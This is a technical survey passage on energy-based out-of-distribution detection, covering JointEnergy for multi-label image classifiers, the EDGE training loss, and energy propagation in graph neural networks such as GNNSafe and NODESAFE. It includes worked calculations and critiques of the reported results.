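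In the original four-label example, the dog walker's score of 3.86 corresponds to a 2.1% chance that no label applies, and the raccoon's 2.63 to a 7.2% chance. The same conversion works on real images from Wang and colleagues. A PASCAL-VOC photograph labelled dog, car, chair and person scores 3.23, which corresponds to about 4%, and an OOD image that the classifier classifies as a bird scores 2.19, or about 11%. The OOD image still gets an 89% chance of containing a known class, so only the ranking is useful here.

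JointEnergy therefore depends only on the $K$ predicted probabilities, whereas in a single-label classifier two inputs can have identical probabilities but different energies. A user who has only the probabilities can compute JointEnergy unless rounding has turned one of them into exactly 1. In single-precision arithmetic this happens at a logit of about 17, so using the logits is safer when they are available.

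The older scores also fit into this picture. Whatever the relationship between the labels, probability theory gives the bounds

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\Big)\;\le\;P(\text{no label}\mid x)\;\le\;1-\max_i p_i$$

The upper bound is exact when the less likely labels apply only if the most likely one does. It ranks images in the same order as the max logit. The lower bound is exact when no two labels can apply together, and where it is above zero, it ranks images in the same order as the sum of probabilities. JointEnergy assumes that labels are independent and falls between the two bounds. Independence is the most sensible of these assumptions for a dog and a person in the same photograph, which helps to explain why JointEnergy usually performs best.

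### The optimality result

Zhang and Taneva-Popova reached a similar conclusion through theory alone in *A Theoretical Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Classification* (SIGIR ICTIR 2023). They describe existing detectors as combinations of a per-label score and a rule for aggregating the scores, and show that some combinations are equivalent. They then prove that JointEnergy is the optimal probabilistic solution when the labels are conditionally independent given the input. They argue that this result explains JointEnergy's success more rigorously than the joint-likelihood interpretation does, and that the score relies on label independence, whereas people had previously thought it exploited relationships between labels.

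The identity above suggests that "optimal" here means ranking inputs by their true probability of being OOD, since no other ranking catches more OOD inputs at the same false alarm rate. JointEnergy produces this ranking if the labels are conditionally independent and the predicted probabilities are correct. Mei and colleagues, including Zhang, later call JointEnergy the optimal probabilistic approach to multi-label OOD problems, which is too strong without those conditions.

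Labels can be conditionally independent given the image even if they often occur together in the dataset. Dogs and people often appear together, for example, but a clear photograph shows whether a person is present, so knowing whether there is a dog adds no information. Dependence matters when the classifier is unsure about several related labels at once, which is likely with unfamiliar images.

Correct probabilities are probably the harder condition to meet. A classifier learns them from its training images, which rarely include any without a label. For NUS-WIDE, Wang and colleagues followed earlier work and used 200,269 of the 269,648 images, because the collection contains invalid and untagged ones. Some untagged images may only lack annotations, but the others contain none of the labelled classes, which is the case the detector has to recognise. A classifier trained on few or no such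 images has to extrapolate when it estimates $P(\text{no label}\mid x)$.

### Related labels and unknown objects

Suppose a classifier has the labels "dog" and "animal", and an unfamiliar creature gets a logit of 1, or a probability of 73%, for each. Every dog is an animal, so the chance that neither label applies is 27%. JointEnergy counts the same evidence twice by multiplying 27% by itself, which gives 7.2%, the same as for the raccoon. Labels that exclude each other cause the opposite error. If an animal is certainly either a cat or a dog, with a probability of 50% for each, the chance that neither label applies is zero, but JointEnergy implies 25%.

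How much double counting matters in practice is uncertain. NUS-WIDE has many broad, overlapping labels, and JointEnergy still beat the max logit there by more than seven points of FPR95. Double counting also raises the scores of familiar images, so the ranking may stay mostly the same. For nested labels such as "dog" and "animal", one could take the largest logit within each family and sum those across families.

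An unfamiliar image that weakly resembles several categories can score higher than a familiar image with one object. A familiar image with a single label at a logit of 3 scores 3.05, while an unfamiliar one with three labels at a logit of 1 scores 3.94. If the probabilities were accurate and the labels independent, that ranking would be correct, since three labels at 73% each make it very likely that at least one applies. The error comes from inflated probabilities, and summing across labels compounds the error. This fits the errors that Aguilar and colleagues examined, where most of the wrongly accepted images activated more than one label.

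The summed score also fails when an unknown object appears beside a known one, but the benchmarks do not count this as an error. If a dog has a logit of 5, the image scores at least 5.01 whatever else it contains. Every term in the sum is positive, so a kangaroo next to the dog can bring the score below 5.01 only by lowering the dog's own logit. The kangaroo may even raise the score by resembling another label. To detect it, a user needs a separate score for each object or region.

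Zolfi and colleagues take a step in that direction by borrowing from object detection, where models learn to distinguish objects of interest from the rest of the image. But they built their OOD test sets by removing classes that overlap with the training labels, so their results do not show how well the method finds an unknown object beside a known one.

*CMOOD* (2024) raises a related objection. Methods for single-label classifiers assume that OOD inputs are far from the known classes in meaning, but in a multi-label setting a new combination of known concepts could also count as OOD. A photograph of a cow on a sofa might be an example. JointEnergy would rate it as very familiar, because both labels score highly and the sum ignores whether they normally occur together. This is a failure only if the definition of OOD includes new combinations of known labels. Under the usual definition, an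 image with two known labels is in-distribution.

### Many absent labels

Each absent label adds a little to the total, and the amount depends on how confidently the classifier rules it out. The table shows what the absent labels contribute if they all have the same logit.

| Logit of each absent label | 1 label | 20 labels | 80 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.313 | 6.3 | 25.1 | 313 |
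| −2 | 0.127 | 2.5 | 10.2 | 127 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.36 | 1.45 | 18.1 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

If 1,000 labels each have a logit of −4, the classifier gives each label about a 98% probability of being absent. Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of roughly one in 76 million that no label applies. Small errors in the individual probabilities hardly matter for classification, but together they produce an absurd estimate for the whole image.

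Absent labels distort the summed score when their contribution varies between images, whereas a constant contribution would raise every image's score equally and do no harm. If the absent labels have logits of −4 in one image and −5 in another, their total contributions differ by about 0.9 with 80 labels and by 11.4 with 1,000. The difference with 1,000 labels is larger than the contribution of a clearly present object with a logit of 8.

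Wang and colleagues suggest summing only the highest-scoring labels when there are very many, arguing that the others contribute almost nothing. The table shows that this is true of one low-scoring label but not of a thousand together. The better reason to leave them out is that their total may be large and noisy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which had at most 81 labels, leaving out the lowest-scoring ones made almost no difference, but this is little evidence of what would happen with the thousands of labels in a product catalogue or medical coding system.

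### Rare labels and the losses meant to help them

*EDGE* studies datasets where some labels are much more common than others. It calls an image a tail sample if all its labels are rare, and a head sample if at least one is common. A classifier trained with binary cross-entropy (the usual yes/no loss, added up over labels) tends to underfit the rare labels and gives them low logits even when they apply. The summed score of a tail image then has no large term, so the image looks OOD. When the researchers removed the images with the most common labels from the test set step by step, FPR95 and AUROC got clearly worse for the remaining images.

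The obvious remedy is to train with a loss designed for rare labels. *EDGE* tests three such losses on a DenseNet-121, with texture images as OOD data. Focal loss gives less weight to cases that the model already classifies well, and asymmetric loss (ASL) does so more strongly for absent labels. Distribution-balanced loss (DB loss) reweights the labels and reduces the loss from absent ones. The last two columns give the mean average precision (mAP) of the classification itself, where higher is better.

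| Training loss | PASCAL-VOC FPR95 / AUROC | MS-COCO FPR95 / AUROC | PASCAL-VOC mAP | MS-COCO mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 4.50% / 98.75% | 33.81% / 95.61% | 87.16% | 74.25% |
| ASL | 32.06% / 94.90% | 81.12% / 78.96% | 87.65% | 74.52% |
| Focal loss | 32.13% / 95.25% | 89.79% / 73.21% | 86.04% | 72.54% |
| DB loss | 86.90% / 77.49% | 99.96% / 50.09% | 86.69% | 74.11% |

All three losses make detection much worse but hardly change classification, so choosing a training loss by classification accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. On MS-COCO, the detector performs at chance with DB loss. ASL gives the best classifier on both datasets but multiplies the FPR95 on PASCAL-VOC by seven.

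If the scores in this experiment are JointEnergy, as the surrounding discussion implies, a likely cause is the combined contribution of absent labels. These losses do less to lower the logits of labels that are already fairly clearly absent, so those logits probably settle closer to zero. Moving the logits of 80 absent labels from −4 to −2 raises their total contribution from 1.45 to 10.2, more than most objects in the picture could add. This would also explain why the damage is greater on MS-COCO, with 80 labels, than on PASCAL-VOC, with 20. *EDGE* does not report the logits needed to check this.

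### Training with outliers for a summed score

The remedy proposed in *EDGE* is a form of outlier exposure. Its loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{EDGE}}=L_{\text{id}}+\alpha L_{\text{conf}}+\beta L_{\text{gap}}$$

$L_{\text{id}}$ is binary cross-entropy on the labelled training images. $L_{\text{conf}}$ is the same loss on auxiliary outliers, with every label marked as absent:

$$L_{\text{conf}}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}-\log(1-p_i(x'))\Big]$$

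By the identity above, this term is the average JointEnergy of the outliers divided by $K$, although *EDGE* presents it as working on probabilities, in contrast to the energy-based third term. Training the model to mark every label as absent on the outliers is therefore the same as training it to lower their JointEnergy. The term also supplies images without labels, which ordinary training lacks.

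The third part concerns the gap between outliers and the hardest familiar images:

$$L_{\text{gap}}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\;E_{\text{joint}}(x')-\bar{E}_k+m)\big]$$

Here $\bar{E}_k$ is the average JointEnergy of the $k$ lowest-scoring in-distribution images, and $m$ is a margin. Suppose this average is 3.86, an outlier scores 2.63 and the margin is 2. The outlier is 1.23 below the average, so the penalty is 0.77. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the outlier's score or by raising the scores of those $k$ images, which are often tail samples. The gap term is off for the first epochs.

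The following results are for a ResNet-50 trained on MS-COCO. LSUN and iSUN contain scenes. "Uniform target" is the original outlier exposure of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, and "energy margins" is the loss of Liu and colleagues. The max logit and the largest label-wise energy rank images identically, so they share a row.

| Training | Score | LSUN FPR95 | Textures FPR95 | iSUN FPR95 | mAP |
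|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | Max logit | 1.08% | 11.19% | 29.80% | 73.79% |
| No outliers | JointEnergy | 0.48% | 7.20% | 26.05% | 73.79% |
| Uniform target | Max logit | 5.79% | 9.38% | 25.42% | 68.47% |
| Uniform target | JointEnergy | 69.19% | 60.30% | 57.67% | 68.47% |
| Energy margins | Max logit | 18.01% | 27.85% | 49.29% | 72.37% |
| Energy margins | JointEnergy | 33.51% | 38.60% | 46.29% | 72.37% |
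| EDGE | Max logit | 0.07% | 4.18% | 20.15% | 73.50% |
| EDGE | JointEnergy | 0.01% | 3.09% | 18.45% | 73.50% |

Both older forms of outlier exposure make JointEnergy perform much worse than it does with no outlier training. *EDGE* attributes this to their origin in single-label classification, where the largest logit determines the prediction. For the uniform target, a more specific reason may be that it evens out an outlier's logits without necessarily lowering them. If all 80 logits are −2, the largest is low, as it should be for an outlier, but the JointEnergy score is still high, at 10.2.

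EDGE's loss improves detection on all three test sets and lowers mAP by only 0.3 points, but it needs both of its outlier terms. With $L_{\text{gap}}$ alone, FPR95 on iSUN rose to 43.14% and mAP fell to 57.98%, although the paper describes either term on its own as an improvement. This is probably because the gap term depends only on a difference between scores, so the scores themselves can drift, as Liu and colleagues found when they tried a single margin. With $L_{\text{conf}}$ alone, FPR95 on iSUN was 20.39% and mAP was 68.18%.

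The gains also depend on the choice of outliers. With NUS-WIDE as the training data, average FPR95 over the test sets was 35.49% when the auxiliary outliers were textures, 7.95% when they were iSUN scenes and 6.45% when they came from 20 ImageNet-22K classes. To choose between auxiliary sets in advance, *EDGE* compares the largest singular values of each set's internal features with those of the training data, and picks the closest set. For MS-COCO and PASCAL-VOC, this selected the same 20 ImageNet classes that Wang and colleagues had used for testing. EDGE's figures therefore cannot be compared with JointEnergy's main results, which come from testing on images that EDGE uses in training.

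### Other ways to improve on JointEnergy

The choice of formula may matter little for a good network. In the same MS-COCO experiment, the plain log-sum-exp of the logits had an FPR95 of 0.75% on LSUN, 9.11% on textures and 27.51% on iSUN. JointEnergy was better by 0.3 to 1.9 points. ViM, which also uses the network's internal features, beat JointEnergy on LSUN (0.27%) and textures (5.76%) but was ten points worse on iSUN.

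Mei and colleagues keep the formula but change the network with spectral normalization, which divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value to limit how much the layer stretches differences between inputs. They argue that in a residual network, where each block adds its output to its input, this also prevents distinct inputs from collapsing together. If each block's added part stretches differences by at most a factor $\alpha$, the features of two inputs stay at least $(1-\alpha)^{L-1}$ times as far apart as the inputs, where $L$ is the number of layers. But dividing by the largest singular value gives the matrix a norm of exactly 1, and with $\alpha=1$ the lower bound is zero, so it doesn't guarantee that distinct inputs stay apart.

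The measured benefit is small and inconsistent. With a network trained on PASCAL-VOC and the 20 ImageNet classes as OOD data, normalizing the first nine layers lowered JointEnergy's FPR95 from 31.37% to 28.49%. AUROC barely changed (93.37% to 93.48%), and average precision fell from 89.29% to 88.11%. Normalizing only the first seven layers raised FPR95 to 48.19%. Mei and colleagues suggest that tight limits on the early layers reduce what the network can represent, but this does not explain well why normalizing two more layers would bring FPR95 back down.

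A predicted probability of 50% can mean that a network has strong evidence both for and against a label, or that it has hardly any evidence. Evidential networks are designed to separate these cases. The network of Aguilar and colleagues does this by predicting a Beta distribution for each label, and it scores an image either by its strongest evidence or by the evidence summed over all labels. In principle this addresses a limitation of JointEnergy, since an unfamiliar image should produce little evidence of any kind, but the gain over JointEnergy was small.

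None of these changes deals with dependence between labels. *CMOOD* explicitly aims to account for label co-occurrence and conditional dependencies, and it represents labels through related concepts. *ML-GOOD* keeps a separate energy for each label but develops its own way to combine them. Its inputs also depend on one another because they are linked nodes in a graph.

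## Propagating energy between neighbouring nodes in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them, such as scientific papers and the citations between them. In node classification, a model predicts a label for each node, such as a paper's topic. It learns from the nodes with known labels, often a small share of the total, and can use both a node's features (here, the words in the paper) and its links. An OOD detector in this setting gives each node its own score.

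The usual model is a graph neural network (GNN). Each layer updates the numbers that represent a node by combining them with those of its neighbours, the nodes that share an edge with it. A common design, the graph convolutional network (GCN), computes

$$Z^{(l)}=\sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}Z^{(l-1)}W^{(l)}\big)$$

Row $i$ of $Z^{(l)}$ represents node $i$ after layer $l$, and $Z^{(0)}$ contains the raw features. The matrix $\tilde A$ has a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and every node paired with itself, $\tilde D$ holds the row sums of $\tilde A$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The last layer outputs the logits. After two layers, a node's logits depend on every node within two links of it, so nodes are not independent inputs, unlike separate photographs.

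### Node energy

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, apply the single-label formula to each node. If $f_{i,c}$ is the logit of node $i$ for class $c$, its energy is

$$E_i=-\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{f_{i,c}}$$

They support this score with a proposition that training with cross-entropy tends to lower the energy of in-distribution nodes. The proof observes that training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Whether the energy falls depends on which of these changes has more effect. For a small gradient step of size $\eta$ taken directly on the logits of a node with correct class $y$, the change is approximately

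$$\Delta E\approx-\eta\Big[p_y(1-p_y)-\sum_{c\neq y}p_c^2\Big]$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. The energy falls whenever the correct class has a probability between 50% and 100%, but it can rise when the model is wrong. With two classes and logits of (0, 2), where the first class is correct, a step of size 1 gives about (0.88, 1.12). The energy rises from −2.13 to −1.70.

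More seriously, the proposition covers only in-distribution nodes. The same weights produce the logits of OOD nodes, so their energy may fall just as far. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, plain energy had an AUROC of 38.80%, meaning that OOD nodes usually scored as more familiar than in-distribution ones.

### The propagation rule

Wu and colleagues' detector, GNNSafe, uses the edges a second time, after the network has computed the logits. It starts from the node energies and repeatedly averages each one with those of its neighbours:

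$$E_i^{(k)}=\alpha E_i^{(k-1)}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}E_j^{(k-1)}$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, $d_i$ is the number of neighbours, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the node's own energy. The default is $\alpha=0.5$ with $K=2$ steps. The idea comes from label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels along edges to unlabelled nodes. Propagating energy assumes homophily, meaning that linked nodes tend to come from similar distributions. Averaging needs no training, and on a large citation graph it increased inference time only from 0.192 to 0.219 seconds.

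Suppose a node has an energy of −3 and its neighbours average −8. One step gives

$$0.5\times(-3)+0.5\times(-8)=-5.5$$

With a threshold of −5, the detector rejects the node before averaging and accepts it afterwards. This corrects a false alarm if the node is an ordinary paper with unusual wording, but the same calculation makes the detector miss a paper on a new topic that cites established work.

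A second step moves the node's energy further, by an amount that also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. Suppose the node has four neighbours at −8, and each of these has nine other neighbours at −8. The first step brings the four neighbours to −7.75, because each also averages in the node's −3, and the second step brings the node to about −6.6. With the default settings, the final score is the sum of a quarter of the node's initial energy, half of its neighbours' average, and a quarter of its neighbours' neighbours' average.

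Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, point out that neighbours influence such a detector twice, first through the network's representations and then through the averaged scores. They also note that an in-distribution node can be linked to one that is out-of-distribution. With two GCN layers and two averaging steps, a node's score can depend on nodes four links away, so it can change even when the node itself has not. A new kind of fraudulent account could probably lower its energy by linking to many ordinary accounts.

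Isolated nodes need separate treatment because they have no neighbouring energies to average. If a program substitutes zero for the missing average, each step halves the node's energy, so a familiar node at −8 would reach −2 after two steps and look new.

### What averaging guarantees

Wu and colleagues state in a proposition that the averaging step lowers a node's energy if its neighbours' average energy is lower and raises it if that average is higher. This is true of any weighted average. They suggest that moving nodes' energies towards those of their neighbours can widen the energy gap between in-distribution and OOD nodes, but the proposition is no evidence that the neighbours' average is a better guide to whether a node is OOD than the node's own energy.

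Averaging can improve detection without widening the gap between in-distribution and OOD energies. If edges have no direction, each step preserves the sum of node energies weighted by each node's number of neighbours. When in-distribution and OOD nodes are in separate graphs, each graph therefore keeps the same degree-weighted average energy, and most of the improvement must come from a smaller spread around that average.

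For example, suppose half the nodes in the in-distribution graph have energies of −9 and half −5, and each node is linked only to nodes with the other value. A separate OOD graph has the same pattern with −7 and −3. Before propagation, AUROC is 75%, because the in-distribution nodes at −5 score as more novel than the OOD nodes at −7. After one propagation step, every in-distribution node is at −7 and every OOD node is at −5. AUROC rises to 100%, although the difference between the two graphs' average energies is still 2.

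### Results with and without propagation

Wu and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, two of which involve real changes of place or time. Twitch contains social networks of game players, one per region, and the classifier predicts whether a player streams mature content. The German network is in-distribution, and the Spanish, French and Russian networks are OOD. Arxiv is a citation graph in which papers from before 2015 are in-distribution and those from after 2017 are OOD.

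In both datasets, OOD nodes can belong to the classes the model was trained on, unlike the OOD images in the multi-label tests. For example, Spanish players are still classified by whether they stream mature content. Cai and colleagues note that a known class from a new source counts as OOD if the aim is to detect new sources, but as in-distribution if the aim is to detect new classes.

The other datasets are Cora (2,708 papers linked by citations), Amazon-Photo (products that people often buy together) and Coauthor-CS (researchers linked by joint papers). These have no natural division by place or time, so Wu and colleagues created OOD nodes by generating a graph with random edges, mixing the features of different nodes, or holding out some classes from training.

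The table gives AUROC for the same GCN with and without propagation. "Separate" means that the OOD nodes are in a different graph from the in-distribution nodes. For altered features, the most natural reading of the paper's description is that the graphs are separate.

| Test | Location of OOD nodes | Plain energy | Propagated energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | Separate | 51.24% | 66.82% |
| Cora, altered structure | Separate | 71.73% | 87.52% |
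| Cora, altered features | Separate | 86.15% | 93.44% |
| Amazon, altered structure | Separate | 98.51% | 99.58% |
| Amazon, altered features | Separate | 97.87% | 98.55% |
| Coauthor, altered structure | Separate | 96.18% | 99.60% |
| Coauthor, altered features | Separate | 97.88% | 99.64% |
| Arxiv | Same graph | 64.20% | 71.06% |
| Cora, held-out classes | Same graph | 91.40% | 92.80% |
| Amazon, held-out classes | Same graph | 93.81% | 97.35% |
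| Coauthor, held-out classes | Same graph | 95.87% | 97.23% |

Propagation improves detection in all eleven tests. Its main risk is that averaging an OOD node's energy with that of in-distribution neighbours can make the node look in-distribution. Seven of the tests can't reveal this problem because their OOD nodes are in a separate graph, with no edges to in-distribution nodes. The largest gains, on Twitch and on Cora with altered structure, come from these seven tests.

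The four tests in a shared graph are more informative. The gain on Cora with held-out classes is only 1.4 points, but on Amazon averaging cut FPR95 from 28.48% to 6.59%, with in-distribution nodes as positives. Averaging can therefore work when in-distribution and out-of-distribution nodes share a graph, though it does not help on every dataset. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports almost no change in AUROC with held-out classes on Citeseer, another citation graph (89.98% to 90.01%). *Text Meets Topology* (2025) reports a fall from 76.96% to 37.13% on its own version of Arxiv, and *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026) lists 16 held-out classes that propagation did not help.

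The average for Twitch hides large differences between regions:

| OOD region | Plain energy | Propagated energy |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 38.80% | 49.07% |
| France | 57.21% | 63.49% |
| Russia | 57.72% | 87.90% |

Nearly two-thirds of the total gain comes from the Russian network, while the Spanish network remains at chance level. Each network contains thousands of players, but there are only three unfamiliar regions, so the average of 66.82% is weak evidence of what would happen with a fourth.

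The comparison with rival detectors on Twitch is also unreliable. For the Mahalanobis score and GKDE, a method that estimates uncertainty on graphs, the summary table gives the Russian result instead of the average. It lists ODIN, a variant of MSP with a temperature and a small change to the input, at 58.16%, but ODIN's three regional results average 67.44%, slightly above GNNSafe. The averages for plain and propagated energy match their regional results, so the comparison between those two is unaffected.

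On Arxiv, the gain grows with the age gap between in-distribution and OOD papers. AUROC rises by about five points for papers from 2018 and 2019, and from 67.70% to 78.35% for papers from 2020. But the detector has little practical use there, since it accepts 87.01% of OOD papers at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution ones.

In *What Information Matters?*, Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026) report similar results for GNNSafe, with average AUROCs of 66.33% on Twitch and 70.58% on Arxiv. The standard deviation across the Twitch regions was 15 points.

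### Training with outlier nodes

GNNSafe++ adds outlier exposure by training the network with the energy margin loss of Liu and colleagues, applied to the propagated energies. The margin was −9, −7 or −5 for in-distribution nodes and between −4 and −1 for outliers, with the values chosen on validation data.

An extra loss could interfere with classification. Wu and colleagues address this with a proposition that a model that satisfies the energy margins also gives the class probabilities that minimise cross-entropy. Their proof establishes the weaker claim that the best classifier can be adjusted to give each node any desired energy without changing its class probabilities, because adding a constant to all of a node's logits changes its energy but not its softmax output.

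So a classifier can in principle be accurate and have the desired energies, but having those energies does not guarantee accuracy. For example, the logits (9, 0, 0) and (0, 9, 0) have the same energy but predict different classes. A real network also computes every node's logits with the same weights, so it may not be able to shift each node's logits independently. The measured accuracies are better evidence that the loss does little harm. On in-distribution nodes, accuracy went from 70.40% to 70.18% on Twitch and from 53.39% to 53.50% on Arxiv.

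Outlier exposure raised AUROC on Twitch from 66.82% to 95.36%, the largest improvement in the experiments. However, the outliers were players from the British network, another region of the same dataset, so training included an example of how a foreign network differs from the German one. On Arxiv, the outliers were papers from 2015 and 2016, the years between the in-distribution and OOD papers, and AUROC rose only to 74.77%. On Cora with held-out classes, AUROC did not improve (92.75%), and FPR95 worsened from 30.83% to 34.08%.

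In slides about the method, Wu and colleagues conclude that propagation contributes more than the margin loss. This is true on Cora with altered structure, where propagation alone gave 87.52% and the margin loss alone gave 75.88%. On Twitch, however, propagation alone gave 66.82% and the margin loss alone gave 84.50%.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *GOLD*, object that nobody can guarantee that the outliers used in outlier exposure represent the OOD data the detector will meet. They instead create artificial outliers from the in-distribution data. A generator learns to imitate the network's internal representations of familiar nodes. The classifier and a small added detector then learn to separate the energies of real and imitated nodes, and the two stages alternate. This reached an AUROC of 99.46% on Twitch without any real outliers, though classification accuracy fell to 68.49%. When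 the generator was trained only once, AUROC was 84.59%, so the result depends heavily on the alternation. On Arxiv the method reached 73.90%, slightly less than GNNSafe++, which trains on real outliers.

### Extreme energies

Yang and colleagues argue that the freedom to shift logits also lets an ordinary GNN give some nodes extreme energies, which averaging then passes on to their neighbours. Suppose a new node with energy −3 has five neighbours, four at −3 and one at −40. The neighbours average −10.4, and one propagation step takes the new node to −6.7, so a single extreme neighbour is enough to make it look familiar.

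Their method, NODESAFE, keeps the propagation rule and adds two penalties during training. One discourages variation between nodes in the length of the logit vector (the square root of the sum of squared logits). The other discourages variation in the sum of the logits, which changes when the same amount is added to every logit. Equal lengths bound the energies, but the upper bound that Yang and colleagues derive for the negated energy is too low. For seven classes and a length of 10, their bound is about 5.7, whereas a single logit of 10 with the rest at zero gives a negated energy of 10.

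Together, the two penalties raised AUROC from 66.82% to 89.99% on Twitch and from 87.52% to 94.07% on Cora with altered structure, but only from 71.06% to 72.44% on Arxiv. Most of the gain on Twitch came from controlling the length, since that penalty alone gave 86.23%. Averaged over the three Cora tests, the length penalty alone raised AUROC only from GNNSafe's 91.25% to 92.57%, while both penalties together reached 94.39%. The penalty on the sum, which suppresses common shifts, was not enough on its own. It gave 65.42% on Twitch and 69.25% on Cora, the latter far below GNNSafe's result.

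*What Information Matters?* also finds that the training loss can matter more than propagation. It uses an information bottleneck loss, which penalises the network for retaining information that does not help predict the label. On Twitch, this loss without propagation gave an AUROC of 70.59%, compared with 66.33% for ordinary training with propagation. On Cora, propagation had the larger effect. Combining the two gave the best result on both datasets.

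### The number of steps and the choice of network

Wu and colleagues varied the number of propagation steps from 1 to 64 for GNNSafe++ on Cora with altered structure. AUROC rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. The weight $\alpha$ also worked best at moderate values, such as 0.5 or 0.7. A higher $\alpha$ gives the neighbours' energies little influence, while a lower one nearly discards the node's own energy.

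They attribute the decline at many steps to oversmoothing, in which repeated averaging makes all the scores alike. In a connected graph, every energy does converge to the same value:

$$\bar E=\frac{\sum_i d_i E_i^{(0)}}{\sum_i d_i}$$

If in-distribution and OOD nodes share a connected graph, the score then cannot distinguish them. But in this test the OOD nodes have their own graph, so mixing cannot bring the two kinds to a common value. If both graphs were connected, detection would approach either perfect separation or a complete reversal, depending on which graph had the higher average. The decline may mean that the graphs have several disconnected pieces, some of which settle on the wrong side of the others. The margin loss may also work less well through many rounds of averaging. It is hard to tell what caused the decline without results for each piece.

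Wu and colleagues also replaced the GCN with three other GNNs and with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which classifies each node from its own features and ignores the edges. Overall, the GNNs detected OOD nodes clearly better than the MLP, but propagation improved the scores with nearly every network. In one of the three Cora tests, the MLP with propagation was about as good as the GNNs with propagation. That MLP detector uses the edges only during propagation, so propagation can sometimes supply much of the information that a GNN gets from its layers.

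## When neighbour averaging helps and when it hurts

Averaging a node's energy with those of its neighbours partly cancels random errors, which makes in-distribution and OOD nodes easier to separate. But it also mixes in energies from neighbours of the other kind, making separation harder. Whether averaging helps overall depends largely on how many of a node's neighbours are of the same kind as the node.

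### A model with two groups of nodes

A toy model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose in-distribution nodes have mean energy $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and OOD nodes have a higher mean $\mu_{\text{out}}$, with a gap $\Delta=\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}}$. Each node's energy is its group's mean plus an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Every node has $d$ neighbours, and a share $h$ of them are in its own group.

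One averaging step, with weight $\alpha$ on the node's own energy, changes the two means to

$$\mu'_{\text{out}}=\alpha\mu_{\text{out}}+(1-\alpha)\big[h\mu_{\text{out}}+(1-h)\mu_{\text{in}}\big]$$

$$\mu'_{\text{in}}=\alpha\mu_{\text{in}}+(1-\alpha)\big[h\mu_{\text{in}}+(1-h)\mu_{\text{out}}\big]$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the new gap:

$$\Delta'=\big[\alpha+(1-\alpha)(2h-1)\big]\,\Delta$$

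The factor in brackets is never more than 1, so averaging cannot widen the gap in this model. Any benefit has to come from the smaller error variance:

$$\sigma'^2=\Big[\alpha^2+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{d}\Big]\sigma^2$$

With the usual $\alpha=0.5$, the gap factor is $h$. With four neighbours, the standard deviation of the error falls to about 0.56 of its original value. If 90% of neighbours are of the node's own kind, the ratio of gap to noise rises by a factor of $0.9/0.56\approx1.6$. If half are, the ratio falls by about 11%. For normally distributed errors, an initial AUROC of 76% rises to 87% in the first case and falls to 74% in the second.

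The two effects cancel at $h\approx0.56$ for a node with four neighbours. For a node with one neighbour, averaging helps only when $h$ is above 0.71, because one extra value removes less noise than four.

### Correlated errors and repeated steps

Neighbours' errors are unlikely to be independent. A GNN has already mixed the features of linked nodes, so if one unusual paper distorts the logits of a node, it probably distorts those of the node's neighbours in the same direction. If the errors within a neighbourhood all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, the variance after one step is

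$$\sigma'^2=\Big[\rho+(1-\rho)\Big(\alpha^2+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{d}\Big)\Big]\sigma^2$$

Averaging over more neighbours does not reduce the shared part of the error, $\rho\sigma^2$. The table gives the factor by which one step multiplies the gap-to-noise ratio when $\alpha=0.5$ and $d=4$.

| Share of neighbours of the same kind | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 1.11 |
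| 0.7 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, most of the benefit at $h=0.9$ is gone, and averaging does harm at $h=0.7$.

Further steps keep shrinking the gap. About 35% of it is left after ten steps at $h=0.9$, and about 3% at $h=0.7$. This hurts the ranking only if the gap shrinks faster than the noise. Each step removes less noise than the one before, because it averages values that were partly computed from the same initial scores. With independent initial errors, $h=0.9$ and no loops in the graph, the first step multiplies the ratio of gap to noise by 1.61 and the second by only 1.28. At $h=0.5$ the loss grows from 11% after one step to 23% after two.

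### Similar classes are not the same as similar novelty

In the graph literature, homophily usually means that linked nodes tend to belong to the same class. Whether averaging energies helps depends on whether linked nodes are both in-distribution or both OOD, and Cai and colleagues stress that one property can hold without the other. A citation between a biology paper and a physics paper links different classes, but both papers are in-distribution if the training data covered both subjects.

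Even a high overall share of links between nodes of the same kind can mislead when one kind is rare. If $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the shares for the two kinds of node, the gap factor becomes

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)(h_{\text{in}}+h_{\text{out}}-1)$$

Suppose 10% of nodes are OOD and scattered at random. Then $h_{\text{in}}=0.9$ and $h_{\text{out}}=0.1$, and 82% of links join nodes of the same kind. The second term is still zero because in-distribution and OOD nodes have the same mix of neighbours.

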